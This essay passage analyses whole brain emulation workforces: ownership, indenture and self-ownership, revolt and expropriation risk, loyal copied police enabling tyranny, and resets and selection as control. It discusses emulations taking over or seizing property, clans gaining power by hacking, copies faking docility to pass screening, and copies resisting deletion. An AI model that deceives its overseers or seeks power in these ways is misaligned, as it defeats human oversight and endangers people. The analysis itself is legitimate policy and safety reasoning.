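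One possible safeguard is to keep an unedited copy of the volunteer and ask her from time to time whether she still agrees to what the owner is doing with the other copies. Her answer would protect them only if the owner had to stop when she said no. She would also need protection. Bradley and Saad point out that making a backup doesn't settle who will ensure that nobody eventually destroys it.

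## Which workforce would be more dangerous and which more trustworthy

Suppose an owner finds a police officer whose docility is real and lasts. He can make a million copies of her and rely on all of them. But the people these officers police can trust them only as far as they can trust the owner, because the officers will arrest anyone he names.

An officer who refuses illegal orders is more trustworthy to the public but less so to her chief. Both owners and workers can be dangerous, since an owner can order an atrocity and workers can decide to seize their owner's property. A peaceful world can still be a bad one. Whether it is good for a trillion emulations to work in misery so that eight billion humans can live in comfort depends on whose lives count.

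### Rich and safe humans

Caplan thinks humans who own docile emulations would be "fabulously rich and safe", because they would own everything the emulations produced and have little reason to fear an organized rebellion. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he objects to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized" in such an economy. He argues that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, even if none of them ran a company.

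Caplan and Hanson debated in October 2016 whether robots would eventually dominate the world. Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson used "dominate" so weakly that, by that usage, tractors already dominate agriculture and Mark Zuckerberg doesn't dominate Facebook. Hanson's usage depends on who does the work, but who gives the orders matters more for judging danger, and in Caplan's scenario humans still give them.

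But not all humans would be owners. A retired teacher with no shares would have neither wages nor dividends, and would depend on the owners' generosity or on a government still strong enough to tax them. Caplan's argument about whether owners are safe from their workers doesn't address the danger owners could pose to her.

It also relies on his doubts about consciousness. He writes that if emulations feel nothing, they suffer no more than paper in a shredder. Bradley and Saad put the chance that such a mind matters as much as a human at at least 1%. At that minimum, a trillion workers would matter as much in expectation as ten billion people, which is more than all the humans alive.

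Doubt about whether emulations are conscious also makes a takeover by them look worse. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that the biggest risk is unconscious uploads replacing humans, leaving nobody to experience anything. Someone who is sure that emulations aren't conscious should therefore want them owned and docile. But a trillion enslaved emulations should look like a disaster to anyone sure they are conscious, even if no human is ever harmed.

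### A 0.5% risk, 100 times a year

Hanson hopes that humans can become the retirees of an economy run by free emulations. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the laws and financial system that everyone relies on, and partly because they have retired friends and relatives. Caplan replies that emulations would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

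He doesn't give the number of generations, but it follows from the other figures. If each generation has the same independent chance h, the chance that at least one of n generations does it is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

If the risk per generation (h) is 0.005, the cumulative risk over 100 generations (n) is 39.4%. To fit 100 generations of 25 years into one year, emulations would have to run about 2,500 times as fast as humans. At 1,000 times human speed, a year contains only 40 generations and the risk is 18%.

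The weak point is independence. The rows below all have an average risk of 0.5% in the first generation but differ after that.

| Assumption about 100 generations | Risk per human year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% every time, independently | 39% |
| 5% chance that institutions are unsound, with a 10% risk per generation; otherwise no risk | 5% |
| Risk falls by a twentieth each generation | 9% |
| Risk grows by a hundredth each generation | 58% |

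In the second row, nobody knows at first whether the new economy's laws are strong enough to protect humans. If they aren't, humans find out quickly, and if they are, later generations add no danger. The third row would fit if each generation that respected human property made doing so more normal. The last row would fit if emulations gradually lost their ties to humans.

Emulations also don't have generations in the usual sense. If a firm starts its workers from the same template every morning, 100 generations are the same woman facing much the same choice 100 times, and she will probably choose the same way each time. The yearly risk might then be much closer to 0.5% than to 40%. But if she did decide to rob humanity, all her copies might make that decision on the same day.

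Hanson didn't challenge the arithmetic. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he replied that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the era might last. Caplan answered that his own argument implied humans were likely to be wiped out within a year, and asked whether it was wrong and, if so, why.

That overstates his own result, since 40% is less than an even chance, although it rises to 63% over two years. Expropriation is also different from extermination, though it could lead to it, because humans who could no longer earn wages would need their investments to buy food.

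According to Caplan, Hanson eventually admitted at the October debate to a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson commented under the post that he had meant to say "at most" 30% and wasn't sure what he had actually said. Spread over 100 generations, his upper limit of 30% for the year is 0.36% per generation, which is not far below the figure Caplan used to alarm him.

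Caplan exempts docile emulations, but they would live just as fast. If their chance of turning on humans were 0.01% per generation, the risk would be 1% per human year and 39% over a 50-year retirement. To keep the 50-year risk below 1%, owners would need workers with less than about a 1 in 500,000 chance of revolt per generation. Selecting workers that reliably would be hard, because some may pass by pretending to be docile.

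### Armies and police made from one person

Someone who wants to seize power normally needs many people to cooperate. Suppose a coup requires 1,000 officers to obey an illegal order, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is about 1 in 23,000. If all 1,000 are copies of one officer in the same situation, the chance is 99%. Human officers don't decide independently either, because many wait to see what their colleagues do. But a plotter with copies can first test the order on one copy in a simulation, and choose a different template if she refuses.

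Shulman describes how a government could copy one saved mind billions of times to staff an ideologically uniform army, bureaucracy and police force. Regular resets would keep the copies' loyalties fixed. Each of the other residents could have a copy watching them. A government could use the copies to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or to enforce a liberal democratic constitution. It could also use them to create a permanent totalitarian state, a danger for which Shulman cites a 2008 essay by Caplan.

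Shulman's officers are loyal to shared aims, so they might turn against a leader who abandoned those aims. Carla, the lawyer who does whatever her supervisor asks, would make a far more dangerous officer, because she would serve whoever controlled her file. Beth, who keeps her promises, might swear to uphold the constitution and then refuse to help overthrow it. But her refusal protects the public only while a plotter can't replace her with Carla, so the public would need some say in which template the police used.

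Loyal copies could also help rivals trust each other. Shulman imagines two hostile countries, each run by its own lineage of copies, sending joint teams to inspect one another for banned weapons. Each team member could raise the alarm independently. Keeping their messages short and public would prevent secret codes, and regular resets would stop them from taking military secrets home. Each country could trust the inspections because its own copies took part. But a citizen with no copies on the team would still have to trust the two governments.

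However, war might become more tempting to a superorganism. Shulman considers two powers, each able to wipe out the other in a surprise attack but only by losing 90% of its own population to retaliation. A 90% chance of death would strongly deter ordinary people from starting a war. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion, then use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace its lost members.

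Hanson saw less reason to worry in 1994. He thought backed-up soldiers were just cheaper military labor, which doesn't clearly favor attack or defense. That may be true once a war starts, but leaders decide whether to start one partly by who will die in it, and an owner with a safe bunker and a saved template would lose only hardware.

### How speed changes the comparison

Docile workers are less likely to revolt but more likely to carry out bad orders. Which danger matters more may depend on how fast emulations run, because fast workers could reconsider their position many times in a calendar year, while a human owner decides at human speed.

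Let m be the yearly chance that someone orders a catastrophe and the workers carry it out. The total yearly risk is then

1 − (1 − m)(1 − h)^n.

Suppose m is 2% and h is 0.01% for docile workers. Suppose self-motivated workers would refuse nine out of ten such orders, so their m is 0.2%, and their h is Caplan's 0.5%. All these figures except Caplan's are invented. A generation is again 25 years.

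| Speed compared with humans | Generations per human year | Yearly risk, docile | Yearly risk, self-motivated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| 100 times | 4 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 2.4% | 18% |
| 2,500 times | 100 | 3.0% | 40% |

Self-motivated workers are 13 times as dangerous as docile ones at 2,500 times human speed, but less dangerous than docile ones at five times human speed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, estimates that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed with current technology. At that speed, Caplan's 40% would shrink to about 0.1% a year, and bad orders would be the main concern.

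If owners let emulated managers run their firms, they would also lose the benefit of their own slowness. The managers would give orders at the workers' speed, which would increase the danger from docile workers.

### Slaves, neighbors and relatives

In 1994, Hanson proposed preventing revolt by giving emulations less reason to want one. He asked why short people don't rise up and kill all the tall people. His answer was that short people know blond people might be next, and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. Neighboring countries have gone to war, and ethnic minorities, slaves and other segregated classes have rebelled.

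He therefore recommended integrating emulations as fully as possible, with emulations living and working with ordinary people and lending and trading through the same institutions. He warned that banishing them to space, the seas or the attic might be ill-advised, and that taxing them unusually heavily or treating them as property, like dogs or software, might be "especially unwise".

The history of slavery supports this only in part. Slaves did rebel, and Louisiana's legislators were frightened enough to demand character references. But slavery in North America lasted for more than two centuries without a revolt ending it, and Haiti is the famous exception because so few other revolts succeeded. Hanson's argument is better evidence that slaves would want to rebel than that they would win. Emulated slaves might have better chances because, unlike cotton pickers, they might run the state's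 armory and its banks.

Friendship is also harder between minds that run at different speeds. A one-hour lunch with a human friend would feel like about six weeks to an emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a human. She could slow down to her friend's speed, but her employer wouldn't accept the lost working time.

Retired emulations may help protect humans because, as Hanson points out, they would be vulnerable in similar ways. If a court let working emulations confiscate a human's savings, it could let them confiscate a retired emulation's too. Workers who own themselves would have reason to oppose this, since they would have retired relatives and expect to retire themselves. Owned workers have no savings to protect, so this restraint exists only if emulations can own property.

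### Workers with interests of their own

Free emulations could refuse to help a dictator, but they would also want things for themselves, and they might not need violence to get them. Hanson noted in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might have to change substantially in a world of copies. If a trillion emulations had one vote each, they would outnumber eight billion humans by 125 to 1 and could tax away all human investments. If they had no votes, they would be closer to the segregated class he warned about. He suggested that large families of copies could easily find someone to represent them in a legislature, but that leaves open how many seats each family should get.

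Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, also thinks property rights may fail. Powerful new kinds of minds could rob others in a coup or a series of small attacks, or influence governments to pass unfair laws. But he thinks alliances would probably shift during such a fight rather than form two clear sides, and some of the weaker parties might make good deals with the eventual winners. If minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, those deals could keep the weaker parties safe forever.

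Emulations would have many reasons to fight each other. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, mentions conflicts between cities, between fast and slow emulations, and between rich and poor clans. The reviewer also thinks copies might resist being ended, although a copy with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to plan an escape. These divisions make a united attack on humans less likely, but humans could still lose everything in a war between emulations.

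### What competition could remove

Emulations could leave humans alone and still produce a future that hardly anyone would want. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen. In the first, emulations rent skills instead of keeping their own. An emulation who can rent an arithmetic module whenever she does her accounts doesn't need to know arithmetic, and she can rent modules for language and decisions too. Anyone who keeps doing these things herself loses out to cheaper rivals. The economy might end up full of complex, intelligent machinery in which nobody is conscious.

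In the second scenario, workers remain conscious but do only drudgery, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humor, love, music and friendship disappear because workers who spend time on them earn less. Those who still value such things, whom Bostrom calls "eudaemonic agents", might die out or survive with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. He would count both outcomes as disasters, since others would have used up resources that could have supported better lives. He claims only that nobody should confidently rule out either scenario.

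The first scenario probably has to wait, because Hanson assumes that engineers can't yet take emulated minds apart and reorganize them. The second could begin as soon as wages fell. Self-ownership offers some protection, since breaks raise output and people who enjoy their work tend to do it better. A lawyer might therefore keep her lunch break and her interest in leases, but this wouldn't protect her marriage or her piano playing if they didn't help her work.

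Competing owners have as much reason as competing clans to remove whatever is unprofitable, so ownership doesn't solve this problem. But it does give the profits to human owners, who can spend them on music and friends, while self-owning workers near subsistence have little to spend on anything. Someone who cares only about human lives may therefore prefer ownership, although it does nothing for the workers whose labor produces the profits.

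Bostrom would tax the activities that crowd out worthwhile lives and subsidize the people who still live them. A single country couldn't do this for long, because more ruthless competitors would outgrow it. He concludes that the policy would require a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself.

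Shulman thinks groups of loyal copies would make a singleton easier to create. They could therefore prevent the competition Bostrom fears, and an obedient police force might be the best available protection against drudgery. But loyal copies would also raise the risk of a singleton with terrible values, and an obedient police force might also be the best way to make a tyranny permanent.

### Debtors with something to lose

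Indentured emulations have more to lose from disorder than slaves do, because they need courts to enforce their release. They also have a grievance that free workers don't. The balance between their stake in order and their grievance changes as they repay their debt.

A lawyer who starts life owing $100 at 5% interest and pays $10 a year would save $100 if a revolution canceled all debts at the start, but only $37 after ten years and nothing after 15. A lawyer with the same starting debt who can pay only $4 a year would have more to gain from a revolution each year, because her debt keeps growing. A workforce of lawyers like the first would probably be quite stable. But if wages fell across the profession, millions of them could become unable to cover their interest at the same time.

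The creditors of indebted emulations might be humans who had hoped to retire safely on those loans. In 1994, Hanson imagined a violent takeover in which uploads refused to repay such loans and grabbed other forms of capital. He compared this to children refusing to repay their student loans, which rarely worries anyone. The comparison works for debtors who expect to be free and have savings one day, but not for those who will owe money for life.

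Debtors can also win without a revolution. In Athens in about 594 BC, Solon canceled debts and banned loans that used the borrower's person as collateral. Emulated debtors with votes could elect someone to do the same. Fixed end dates would give them less reason to do so, as would lenders' choosing promise-keepers. Promise-keepers would also be less likely than Carla to help a lender break the law.

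### Choosing the first emulations

All of these workforces would begin with a small number of scanned people, so choosing them well could be a relatively easy precaution. Shulman suggests trying to shape early emulations "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". Without such efforts, competition might produce inhuman values before anyone could control it. If the first emulations were benevolent, any superorganisms or singleton they formed might stay closer to human values.

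In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon thought emulations could probably help to make artificial general intelligence safe. They are a relatively known quantity because they start with human values, although she illustrated the downside with a picture of marching soldiers. Like Shulman, she had repeated tests and resets in mind, along with carefully designed roles.

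Salamon noted that Big Brother could use resets too. She compared the arrangement to the panopticon, a prison design that lets a guard watch any inmate at any time, and thought moral objections might prevent it. The methods for keeping an emulation benevolent are much the same as those for keeping one docile, so the public would need to know who was using them and for what.

Salamon also hoped that emulations would provide time to design safety measures. If a leading team were four years ahead of its rivals and ran its emulations 1,000 times as fast as humans, the emulations would have 4,000 years for this work. But 4,000 years is 160 generations, and at Caplan's 0.5% per generation, the chance of a takeover in that time is about 55%. Resets could lower the risk, but the emulations would lose what they had learned. Salamon also warned that a single clan could use its copies to take over,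 by economic means or by hacking.

The 2026 memo is more skeptical. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives only 20 years of extra work. An emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, far more than a human expert or an AI system. Drugs and small genetic differences can change someone's personality, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like a person who was drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. Careful selection wouldn't remove this last doubt, because the candidates will have shown their good character in ordinary human lives.

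Emulation research could also be dangerous before it produces any workers to choose between. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to make partial emulations before whole ones, and that the partial ones would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concentrates on the conditions in which emulations arrive. It argues that an earlier arrival would be safer, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. In 1994, Hanson also argued against delay, because cheaper hardware would give the first few emulations a bigger advantage over latecomers, and a sudden transition could be militarily unstable. If the memo's hardware estimates are right, computers are still slow enough for a gradual start.

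Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more people would be among the first emulations. But using more people also makes it more likely that some emulations will disobey. If a police force uses ten unrelated templates instead of one, and each has a 10% chance of disobeying its government, the chance that at least one group of copies disobeys rises from 10% to 65%. This is good if the government is attempting a coup that needs all ten groups, but bad if one group could seize a nuclear weapon by itself. A government could use many templates for its police and still require officers copied from several unrelated templates to approve any use of its most dangerous weapons.

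Eckersley and Sandberg's other condition is security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if emulations and humans can enforce property rights over computing time, but expect it to destabilize relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. A thief could then run an army of emulations on other people's computers, and choosing benevolent people for the official templates wouldn't prevent this.

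Benevolence may also be hard to combine with ownership. Bradley and Saad argue that morally acceptable development has to avoid both creating minds that threaten humanity and mistreating minds that deserve moral concern. A company that screened candidates for kindness might find a lawyer who would never harm a human, but she would probably also object to what the company did to her copies. If the company then replaced her with someone who didn't object, it would be selecting for docility again.

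The table separates ownership by many competing firms from ownership by one state or firm, because bad orders are much more dangerous when one owner controls the whole workforce.

| Regime | Favored traits | Who holds power | Main failure | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership by many firms | Ability, with enough docility to limit resistance | Template owners | Mass mistreatment, and revolt by workers with nothing to lose | Legal protection for emulations, a way to earn freedom, secure templates |
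| Ownership by one state or firm | Loyalty to the ruler | Whoever chooses the template | Permanent tyranny | Officers who refuse illegal orders, unrelated templates, public inspection |
| Indenture | Reliable repayment, promise-keeping or pliability | Lenders, and clans that can finance themselves | Lifelong debt, then mass default or a slide into ownership | Fixed end dates, limits on interest, no right for lenders to edit or copy |
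| Self-ownership | Love of work, low wage demands, loyalty to the clan | Rich clans and human investors | Expropriation of humans, and competition that removes what makes lives good | Shared courts, savings for emulations, slower running speeds, support for worthwhile lives |
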